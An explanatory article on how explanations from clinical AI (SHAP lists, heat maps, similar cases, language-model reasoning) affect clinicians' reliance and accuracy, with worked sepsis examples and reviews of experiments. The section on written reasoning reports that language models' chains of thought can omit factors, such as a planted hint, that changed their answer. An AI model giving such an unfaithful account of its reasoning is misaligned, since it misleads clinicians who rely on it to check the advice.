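# How interpretable AI recommendations affect clinicians' judgement and professional learning

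## What does a clinician see when an AI system explains its advice?

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to rule-based programs of the late 1950s. Most clinical AI now uses a statistical model instead. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients, often thousands of them, and it turns a new patient's measurements, or an image, into a prediction. Such models are often too large for anyone to follow from input to output, so developers add an explanation, meaning anything on the screen that shows why the system gave its advice.

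People want AI systems to explain their advice for several reasons that are easy to confuse. An explanation might lead a clinician to trust the system more, make better decisions with its help, or develop skills that last when the system is off. Any of these effects can occur without the others.

Sepsis, a disordered response to infection that can damage organs and kill, is a convenient example because clinicians can assess it with hand-scored charts or with AI. In April 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues describe in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024). It combines up to 22 measurements into a score from 0 to 100. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* page, includes a sample screen with two lists under the score,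 headed "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" and "Parameters Decreasing Risk of Sepsis". In April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a Bayesian Health product that puts a "Sepsis Risk High" flag in the patient's record, with a summary of clinical factors that may have contributed.

### A score anyone can add up

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a cough and a fever. A British hospital would score her using the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which gives points for six bodily measurements and for needing supplemental oxygen.

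| Measurement | Invented patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Air or oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98 mmHg | 2 |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

*Suspected sepsis* (2025), from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, classifies a patient with suspected infection and a total of 7 or more as being at high risk of severe illness or death.

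NEWS2 is an interpretable model, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow how it gets from inputs to output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The doctor can see that a systolic pressure of 101 instead of 98 would have taken off a point and moved the patient down to moderate risk, and can decide how much weight to give that small difference. The doctor can also see that the chart omits age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen or for other reasons. NICE tells clinicians to interpret the total in light of the person's underlying physiology and lets them raise the risk level on their own judgement.

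In *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score*, Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) note that machine-learning models have predicted sepsis better than whole-number scores like this one, but hospitals use the models less, partly because they are harder to interpret.

### What moved the prediction

For a high-risk patient, NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* recommends an urgent assessment, considering other diagnoses, and blood tests that include lactate. Suppose the lactate comes back at 3.6 mmol/L and the hospital also runs a machine-learning model, which puts the risk of sepsis at 62%. Nobody can read the model the way they can read the chart, so the doctor gets a post-hoc explanation, which separate software produces after the model has made its prediction.

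The usual form is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the prediction, and the usual method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced. The shares often add up in log-odds. The odds of sepsis are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so that zero means 50%. With invented numbers:

| | Log-odds |
|---|---|
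| Baseline (the model's average output) | −2.0 |
| Lactate | +1.2 |
| Low blood pressure | +0.8 |
| Age | +0.5 |
| **Total** | **+0.5** |

The baseline corresponds to a risk of about 12%, and the total to 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%. The shares add up only in log-odds, not in percentages. The same +0.5 for age raises the risk from 12% to 18% when it is added first, and from 50% to 62% when it is added last.

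To compute the shares, the software starts from the average prediction, as if it had no measurements for this patient. It then brings the measurements in one at a time and records how far each one shifts the expected prediction. In a complicated model the shift depends on the order. Suppose that lactate by itself would add 0.6 and low pressure by itself 0.2, while the two together add 2.0, because in the training data the combination was much worse than either alone. With lactate first, lactate gets 0.6 and pressure the remaining 1.4. With pressure first, pressure gets 0.2 and lactate 1.8. SHAP averages over all the orders, which yields the 1.2 and 0.8 in the table. In general, for a set *F* of inputs, the share of input *i* is

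$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where *f(S)* is the expected prediction when the software has only the inputs in *S*. Twenty-two inputs have more than four million subsets, so the ImmunoScore estimates its shares by random sampling, in 100 rounds.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction into shares among its inputs has three reasonable properties: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when its effect grows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof holds only after someone has chosen what the prediction should be when some inputs are missing, and that the three properties don't determine that choice. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over patients who share the known measurements. The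 "interventional" version that Bhargava and colleagues used for the ImmunoScore fills in the missing values without regard to the known ones. When measurements are correlated, as lactate and blood pressure are, the two versions can give different shares for the same patient.

A doctor can also misread a correct number. The +0.8 for blood pressure looks like the amount by which the model's output would fall without the low reading, leaving −0.3, or 43%. In the model just described, removing the reading lowers the output by 1.4, to −0.9, or 29%. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for heart disease. A plot of SHAP values suggests that predicted risk rises with age, but raising one patient's age while holding everything else fixed lowers the model's prediction, because the shares of the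 other inputs change too. A doctor can safely read a share as the effect of changing that input only if the model is close to a simple sum of separate effects, and a list of shares doesn't show whether it is.

By contrast, *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) reports very positive results. Thirty doctors, nurses and other clinicians viewed the ImmunoScore's screen. They interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all preferred the screen that included them. Several of the researchers had also developed the device. A bigger limitation is that the study mainly measured comprehension and self-reported understanding, and did not test whether clinicians made better decisions. Clinicians could evidently identify which factors raised a score, but that is easier than working out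 what the model would do with a slightly different patient.

The numbers measure how much each factor affected the model's output, not whether it causes the disease. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, a 2026 study, gives this warning about its own SHAP results, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example of how much the two can differ. In it, diabetes raises a certain measurement, and so does a second factor that is otherwise unrelated to diabetes. Once the model has the measurement, a high value of the second factor partly explains it and makes diabetes less likely. The second factor therefore gets a negative share and looks protective, even though it does not protect against diabetes.

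Something similar may be happening in the FDA's specimen screen. The patient scores 92, in the very-high category, and the list of parameters "decreasing risk" includes a white cell count of 11.5, slightly above the usual range. A raised white count does not protect against sepsis. It is more likely on the list because the patient is being compared with people in the training data, who all had a suspected infection already and many of whom probably had higher counts. A clinician could not tell this from the heading above the list. Clinicians also need to interpret the score with care, since the FDA warns that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis.

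### Similar cases and counterfactuals

Some systems explain their advice by showing similar past patients instead of listing factors. The software represents each patient's data as a row of numbers on a common scale, measures the distance from the new patient to each past one, and shows the closest patients with their outcomes. For images, the numbers usually come from an inner layer of a neural network. Our invented patient might appear beside five others, three of whom had sepsis.

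Which five cases the clinician sees depends on how the system measures distance between patients. If age weighs heavily, the five are old people with all sorts of infections. If lactate weighs heavily, they may include a young man who had just had a seizure, which raises lactate without any infection. If the distance measure is unrelated to the model's calculation, the cases may still be instructive about patients, but they don't explain why the model gave 62%.

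A counterfactual explanation describes a patient close to the real one for whom the prediction would have been different. The software searches for the smallest change that moves the prediction across the alarm threshold. If the threshold is 50% and each mmol/L of lactate adds 0.5 to the score in the simple additive version of the model, the explanation would be that a lactate just under 2.6 instead of 3.6 would have raised no alarm. This doesn't guide treatment, because lowering the lactate would not by itself clear an infection. The explanation may also hold only at a single point. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is uninformative about the model unless it holds across some region, either around the altered case or around the original one. In an erratic model, a lactate of 2.5 might silence the alarm and 2.4 might set it off again, and the person who receives the explanation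 cannot tell whether the model is erratic.

### Written reasoning

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can explain its advice in a paragraph that looks more like a colleague's note than any other format does. For this patient, it might write: "Fever, cough and fast breathing suggest a chest infection. A lactate of 3.6 with a systolic pressure below 100 suggests poor blood flow to the tissues. Dehydration could explain some of these findings. Early antibiotics are reasonable."

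A written explanation also comes with the weakest guarantee that it reflects how the recommendation was produced. SHAP contributions must at least add up to the prediction, but no comparable rule ties a written explanation to the recommendation. Reasoning can affect the recommendation only if the model writes it first, and even then the stated considerations may not be the ones that determined the result. When a language model writes up the output of a separate risk model, its explanation can include clinical reasoning that was never part of the risk model.

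### Heat maps

For images the standard explanation is a heat map, and Gambetti and colleagues name Grad-CAM as the widely used method, with skin lesions among its applications. Suppose a neural network gives a photographed mole a high score for melanoma. The network passes the photograph through layers of small pattern detectors, and the last of these layers leaves a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some learned pattern turned up. Grad-CAM calculates how much the melanoma score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly, and averages the answer into one weight per grid. It multiplies every grid by its weight, adds them together, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the result over the photograph in colour:

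$$\text{map}=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k\Bigr)$$

where *A_k* is the *k*-th grid and *w_k* its weight.

In one common design, the heat map starts as a 7 by 7 grid and the photograph is 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth contours appear when the grid is stretched over the photograph. A red patch over the left edge of the mole shows where the evidence lay, but not whether it was the ragged border, the pigment, or a hair across the skin. Formats may also differ in their effects on clinicians. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found clearer signs of benefit to decisions from example-based explanations than from heat maps.

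### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to a clinician. It can be one without the other. If a network scored a mole by the hair in the image, a map centred on the hair would be faithful, but a clinician would find it implausible. A fluent paragraph about border irregularity would sound right but misstate what the network used.

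Researchers can easily measure an explanation's plausibility by asking clinicians, but faithfulness is harder to measure, and the published figures for it can mean little. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, gave ten clinicians in Pavia real Covid-19 cases with a prediction of hospital or home care. Each case came with three explanations: a Bayesian network (an interpretable model that links findings by probabilities), SHAP values, and a small tree of if-then rules. The team measured fidelity as agreement between the post-hoc explanation's result and the model's output. They agreed in 50 of 50 cases for SHAP and 48 of 50 for the tree. But SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. An explanation can also match the model's output of "hospital" while giving entirely different reasons from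 the ones the model used.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. One hope is that explanations will help clinicians catch errors. If a faithful list puts lactate at the top, the doctor checks the lactate result and may find that somebody typed 36 instead of 3.6. A list that is merely plausible could lead her to check something else, and even faithful explanations may fail to expose errors. Another hope is that explanations will help clinicians combine their knowledge with the model's. The model draws on thousands of records, but the doctor knows that this patient had a seizure in the ambulance, and she can use the explanation to decide which part of the prediction to discount. Explanations are also hoped to teach medicine, and for that the reasons must be true of the disease as well as of the model. A trainee who learns from a faithful account of the ImmunoScore's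 specimen patient could conclude that a slightly raised white count is reassuring.

### Counting reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. To measure both errors, researchers need cases with known answers, including some where the advice is wrong, and they have to count the cases with right and wrong advice separately. A stricter design also records the clinician's answer before showing the advice, because a clinician who had already reached the same answer did not rely on it.

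An invented example shows why the separate counts matter. An AI advises on 100 cases and is right on 80. Without an explanation, a clinician follows 90% of the right advice and corrects 40% of the wrong advice. With a persuasive explanation, the clinician follows 95% of the right advice but corrects 25% of the wrong advice.

| Invented example, 100 cases | No explanation | Persuasive explanation |
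|---|---|---|
| AI right on 80: right advice followed | 72 | 76 |
| AI right on 80: wrong advice corrected | 8 | 5 |
| **Correct decisions** | **80** | **81** |
| AI right on 60: right advice followed | 54 | 57 |
| AI right on 60: wrong advice corrected | 16 | 10 |
| **Correct decisions** | **70** | **67** |

With the better AI, the explanation leads to one more correct decision overall, so a trial that reported only accuracy would show a small benefit. But the clinician catches five of the AI's errors instead of eight. With the weaker AI, the same habits lead to three fewer correct decisions. If *a* is the proportion of cases on which the AI is right, the clinician gets 40 + 50*a* correct without the explanation and 25 + 70*a* with it, so the persuasive explanation improves accuracy only when the AI is right more than 75% of the time. A hospital that uses a model on patients unlike those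 it was trained on may not know whether it is that accurate. This calculation assumes that the clinician's habits stay the same as the AI gets worse, though a clinician who noticed the decline might become more careful.

Raw agreement is an even less useful measure. In the invented example, it rises from 84 cases to 91 with the better AI, and most of the increase is agreement with correct advice. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions on average, though half of the predictions they saw were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted about 72% of the incorrect ones. The study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, which was not always the best decision. No group saw the predictions without explanations, so the explanations may not have affected how often clinicians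 agreed.

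## Can an explanation show a clinician that the advice is wrong?

An explanation can expose an error such as the lactate of 3.6 mistyped as 36 only if it is faithful and makes the fault visible. A list that prints the value 36 shows the fault more clearly than a red bar labelled "lactate". The doctor also needs time to look and has to know that 36 is hardly possible in a patient who is awake and talking.

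If each of these three conditions held in 80% of the cases where the ones before it held, the explanation would expose about half of such errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In other errors, the reasons themselves are sound. A woman with a fever, low blood pressure and a high lactate may have a clot in her lung and no sepsis, but a faithful list would still show her doctor three good reasons to diagnose sepsis.

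### Explanations that miss the fault

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful to the model. If it were, hospitals could use the explanation instead of the model. It must therefore misrepresent the model in some cases, and a clinician cannot tell whether the current patient is one of them. Rudin is describing explanations that are themselves simpler models imitating the original. A SHAP list only summarises one prediction. It can be accurate but incomplete, and the fault in the advice may lie in what it omits.

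*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) concedes that explanation methods have produced reassuring results even for untrained models. An untrained model has learned nothing about disease, so whatever looked sensible in those explanations cannot have come from medical knowledge in the model.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a team that trained three neural networks to grade dementia in Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. All three were more than 82% accurate. The team then applied LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model with a simple one for cases similar to the one being explained. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have approximated some of them badly. A neurologist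 looking at one of these maps has no way to tell which.

Heat maps on chest X-rays have the same ambiguity. If a map misses the diseased part of the lung, either the network ignored the disease or the map is wrong about what the network used. Only the first is a reason to doubt the network's advice. Rajpurkar, who studied such maps at Harvard Medical School, says in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that they "are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

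A saliency map can accurately show which parts of an image a network used without revealing that its conclusion is wrong. Rudin reproduces two maps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other that it is a transverse flute. They look essentially the same, because both highlight the animal's face and edges. A radiologist who sees a red patch over the correct part of a lung has a similar problem, since the map might look no different if the network had mistaken a tumour for an infection.

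Explanations that list measurements are easier to check than those that highlight pixels. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that an entry in a health record has a plain meaning, unlike a single pixel. If the explanation highlights glucose and body mass index, a doctor can ask whether those should matter for this patient.

Even then, an odd-looking reason may not be a mistake. In a well-known case, a model that predicted death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. It did so because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The model correctly predicted how patients would fare under the usual care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been dangerous. As with the white cell count on the ImmunoScore's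 screen, a doctor could not have worked this out from a list of factors.

### When the fault was in plain view

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the remaining condition by making the fault about as visible as a heat map allows. They surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states from April 2022 to January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Everyone read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

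Some of the advice came from models that the team had deliberately biased. One of them rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Clinicians without AI were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Standard advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that the heat maps recovered 2.3 of those points, about a fifth of the loss, but the difference was not statistically significant.

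The result is strong evidence against the hope, which US regulators had also encouraged, that clinicians will spot bad reasoning once they can see it. It has two limits. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to treat a highlighted collarbone as a warning and could as easily have blamed an imprecise image. Nine cases were also too few for anyone to notice that the tool kept finding pneumonia in very old patients, as staff on a ward might over several months.

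The survey is almost four years old, but later work has found similar behaviour. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of paediatric care by McCradden and colleagues. Many participants in that study failed to notice that two explanations prioritised opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They had recognised the contradiction but trusted the model over their own knowledge.

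The think-aloud sessions in Pavia suggest that extra time doesn't help clinicians recognise wrong advice either. Two of the ten clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' study of Covid-19 admissions, one from emergency medicine and one from infectious diseases, talked through their reasoning aloud. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and more than 30 on each tree of if-then rules. The emergency doctor spent longer studying the patient's details in the five cases where the prediction was wrong. Both doctors still agreed with nine predictions out of ten, so each must have accepted at least four of the five wrong ones.

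Two people are too few to prove much, and the study's design made agreement likely. Every clinician saw five correct predictions before the five incorrect ones, and the incorrect ones were mostly borderline cases, where agreeing with a wrong prediction is a less serious error than in a clear case. Across all ten clinicians, those with more years of practice tended to agree more often, while the three who said they were familiar with AI agreed with only 70% to 80% of predictions. If these patterns held in a larger group, they would suggest that knowing how models fail matters more for catching errors than clinical experience does. But Lack and colleagues also cite a 2026 dermatology study by Xu and colleagues that suggests the opposite. When shown explanations, lay people deferred more to the AI, while experienced physicians resisted incorrect advice better.

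In at least one experiment, heat maps did help experts reject bad advice. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring base part of their defence on a study by Senoner and colleagues, who asked radiologists to find lung lesions on chest X-rays with AI help. Radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's output, and were more likely to overrule it when it was wrong. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the contrast with Jabbour and colleagues' result. A heat map shows a radiologist where to look for a lesion, and the radiologist can check whether one is there without reasoning about how the network works. But a clinician must infer the cause of acute respiratory failure from the history, the blood tests and the X-ray together, so a heat map does little to settle the diagnosis.

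### Validate, simplify or keep explaining

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden‐Rayner and Beam concluded in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods could not support decisions about individual patients. They wanted developers to concentrate on validating models both internally, on patients from the same source as the training data, and externally, on patients from elsewhere. They also warned against making explanations a condition of clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* observes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA has allowed onto the market use models that people cannot interpret. A rule requiring explanations would therefore in practice require post-hoc ones.

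Cinà and colleagues reply that this is a false choice, because a hospital can demand both thorough validation and an explanation. They are right that the two are compatible, but it is harder to say whether an explanation adds anything once validation is done. It might help a doctor judge whether the advice is wrong about a particular patient, which she can't learn from validation because it only measures how often the advice is wrong.

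An odd-looking explanation would have to be a very good signal of error to justify reversing a prediction, though. Suppose a yes-or-no prediction is right for 90 patients in 100, and the explanation looks odd for five of the ten wrong predictions and nine of the 90 right ones. A doctor who reverses every prediction with an odd explanation corrects five errors and introduces nine, leaving 86 right answers instead of 90. At this accuracy, odd explanations would have to be more than nine times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones before reversing those predictions reduced errors. The same explanations are much more useful as a prompt to look again, because re-examining those 14 patients would give the doctor a chance to catch half of the model's errors.

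Lack and colleagues draw on an argument for validation that the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019. In his view, clinicians are right to use drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because good trials have shown what happens when a certain kind of patient takes them. Doctors gave aspirin for pain on that basis for most of a century. London saw no reason to require more than evidence of benefit from an algorithm, especially if a simpler model would miss more diagnoses.

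Cinà and colleagues answer that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because someone has to understand it well enough to keep its failures under control. They add that trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients, and that developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. The most important weakness of the drug analogy here is that a doctor who gets a sepsis alarm has to decide whether to believe it before the outcome is known, whereas a doctor who gives aspirin can usually find out within hours whether the pain has gone. The doctor is also expected to overrule the alarm sometimes. London's argument is a good reason to adopt a tool that has done well in trials, but it doesn't help her decide whether to believe a particular alarm.

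Rudin would replace explained black boxes with interpretable models wherever these perform as well, and proposes that the law forbid black boxes in such cases. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts arrests about as accurately. Long forms are also prone to error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and few people will find it. It is also easier to see what a short model leaves out. A judge could see at once that the score ignores the seriousness of the present crime, much as a doctor can see that NEWS2 ignores lactate.

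London and Rudin disagree less than it seems. Choosing an interpretable model doesn't disadvantage patients if it is equally accurate, and Rudin's proposed ban doesn't apply if it is less accurate. They disagree about how often each situation occurs, which varies by task. Rudin expects little difference in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful measurements, and accepts that interpretability is much harder even to define for images. In sepsis, simpler models have so far been somewhat less accurate.

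A model that is interpretable in principle may also be opaque to its users. Clinicians in the Pavia study gave the Bayesian network the lowest ratings for both clarity and usefulness, and the two who thought aloud often skipped it. Rudin might well answer that a model its users can't follow isn't interpretable in any useful sense. If so, developers have to test interpretability with clinicians, just as they would test an explanation.

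Hildt argues that the general dispute can't be settled, because the need for an explanation depends on the tool and the setting. One of Hildt's cases, a Danish system, monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a probable cardiac arrest. On recorded calls it detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. In a randomised trial, however, its alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised, apparently because the dispatchers tended to disregard the alerts. Hildt suggests that the lack of any explanation may have contributed, but nobody has studied the reasons, and the many false alarms could also account for it. A dispatcher probably couldn't study a list of factors while a caller waits for instructions on chest compressions. Knowing before the shift how often the alarm is right would probably help more. A neurologist reviewing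 an Alzheimer's prediction has days to compare a highlighted region with the scan, so a map that accurately shows which regions the prediction relied on could be useful.

Blackman reviews the arguments for and against black boxes and finds the objections compelling when the systems act autonomously, but not for medical AI as a whole. This case-by-case view fits the experiments better than a general rule. Explanations have helped when they pointed experts to something they could check directly, and have done little when experts had to diagnose a fault in the model.

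### Reasons written by a language model

Written reasoning seems to give clinicians much more to check. Many language models now produce a chain of thought, which is text they generate before their final answer and use to produce it. Developers introduced it because it makes answers more accurate. A clinician can read it as a record of how the model reached its recommendation, or as an argument about the patient to judge on its merits.

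A model's chain of thought is an unreliable record of how it reached its answer. To test this, a researcher can add an irrelevant hint to a case, such as a remark that a senior colleague suspects a clot in the lung, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the diagnosis but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Lack and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2025, including work by the AI company Anthropic on models of the kind it makes, which found that chains of thought do not always reflect the process that produced the answer. The models in those studies are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to a system that a hospital might buy today. But a doctor reading one chain of thought still cannot run the comparison, and often sees only a summary of the reasoning, which a smaller model may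 have written.

Lack and colleagues expect such text to encourage deference. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble a person thinking, so readers come to see the system as capable of judgement. If they also believe it is better informed than they are, they may let its judgement replace their own. The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and Lack and colleagues say that human-like wording makes deference possible without necessarily causing it. They would actively discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers.

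That seems too strong if the clinician treats the text as an argument. According to the paragraph about the 71-year-old, her systolic pressure was below 100 and dehydration could explain some of the findings. Her doctor can check the first statement against the chart and the second against medical knowledge, whether or not either influenced the model. A false statement about the patient is a good reason to distrust the advice that rests on it. The danger is that language models are very good at producing arguments, so they can give a good argument for a wrong recommendation.

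Recent experiments give little sign that written explanations help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice 40.0% of the time without natural-language explanations and 37.7% with them. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20), so the explanations could have cut the odds of an override by almost a third or raised them by a fifth.

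Another approach is to give clinicians something to verify. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues generally for verification over explanation, and for a language model the obvious form is a citation that the reader can open. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to what it finds. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

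Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so part of the gap may have another cause. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, and the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have come up on harder questions.

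The citations were informative, so it would be unfair to call this carelessness. In 144 cases, a physician and CORA disagreed, one of them was right, and a citation seemed to support CORA. CORA was right in 121 of these cases. Physicians' final answers were correct in 101 of the 144, so they would have done better by siding with CORA every time. It is reasonable to give weight to citations this reliable, but doing so makes it hard to catch the cases where CORA is wrong.

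These physicians also had to inspect every source before they could continue, which people seldom do outside an experiment. Lack and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked through to check it, and a 2025 study suggesting that even random citations can raise trust. Opening the source did not help much with the 23 wrong answers that seemed to have support. To keep the right answer, a physician needed a reason for doubt that didn't come from the citations, such as confidence in the diagnosis she had made before seeing CORA's answer.

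## Do explanations make clinicians' decisions more accurate?

Physicians who consulted CORA became more accurate overall even though they often accepted its errors. An explanation could likewise improve decisions without exposing a mistake, by persuading clinicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to give some clinicians the advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. If they compare explained advice with no advice, the advice alone may account for all of the improvement.

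Experiments comparing AI advice with and without explanations have produced opposite results. In one recent experiment, a language model's written reasons appeared to raise radiologists' accuracy by 7 percentage points. In another, they appeared to lower primary care physicians' accuracy by 8 points.

### Skin photographs in primary care

The 8-point loss comes from the dermatology study that Lack and colleagues cite as evidence that experienced physicians resist incorrect advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to each diagnose 12 skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026.

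The physicians typed three diagnoses for each photograph, most likely first. A neural network also gave a diagnosis, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right about 79% of the time. Each physician saw the network's advice in one of four formats. Some saw only the diagnosis and the network's confidence in it. The others also saw either a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph in which GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images, gave reasons for the diagnosis.

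Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. AI advice raised this by about 21 points on average. The bare prediction helped most, adding 25.8 points, and the written explanation least, adding 17.7. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) quotes the same two figures from the published version. The difference between these gains was not significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better). The experiment therefore doesn't show that written explanations made physicians less accurate than the bare prediction did, but it makes a large benefit from them unlikely.

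With the AI's help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in about a third of cases, whereas copying the AI would have made it right in nearly four-fifths. Their accuracy rose from 16% to nearly 60% if a case counts as correct when any of their three diagnoses was right. Many physicians evidently added the AI's diagnosis to their list but ranked another first. Under-reliance lowered their accuracy far more than over-reliance could have, and none of the explanations eliminated it.

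One apparent advantage of written explanations was that physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. Xu and colleagues call this better calibration, but a correlation shows only that confidence and accuracy rise together. It would have been the same if every physician had been 30 points too confident. The figure is also imprecise because only about 38 physicians saw written explanations.

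Lay people responded differently. In a separate experiment, 623 of them judged whether moles were melanomas with help from an AI that was right in 10 of every 12 cases. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, and written explanations helped most.

| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

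The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. On these figures, people decide more accurately with the explanations than with the prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The explanations rarely included signs that weren't there. For one harmless but irregular mole that the network had classified as a melanoma, the explanation was that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and a lay reader has no way of knowing that some harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

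### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the clinicians "caught AI errors". Xu suggests in the article that clinicians notice a bad explanation because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

The main evidence for this is that wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the format. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Each physician saw two or three cases with wrong advice. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, copying every mistake would have lowered their accuracy by only 11.5 points. The lay people, who started near 70%, could have lost about six times as much. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis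 to the AI's wrong diagnosis, since both score zero.

A second measure in the study has a related problem, because it reflects lack of skill as well as deference. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they got none of the cases right where the AI was wrong. Each participant saw two or three such cases, so a physician who ignored the AI completely, and was right 11.5% of the time, would have about a 74% chance of being labelled deferential. For a lay person who ignored the AI, the chance would be about 9%.

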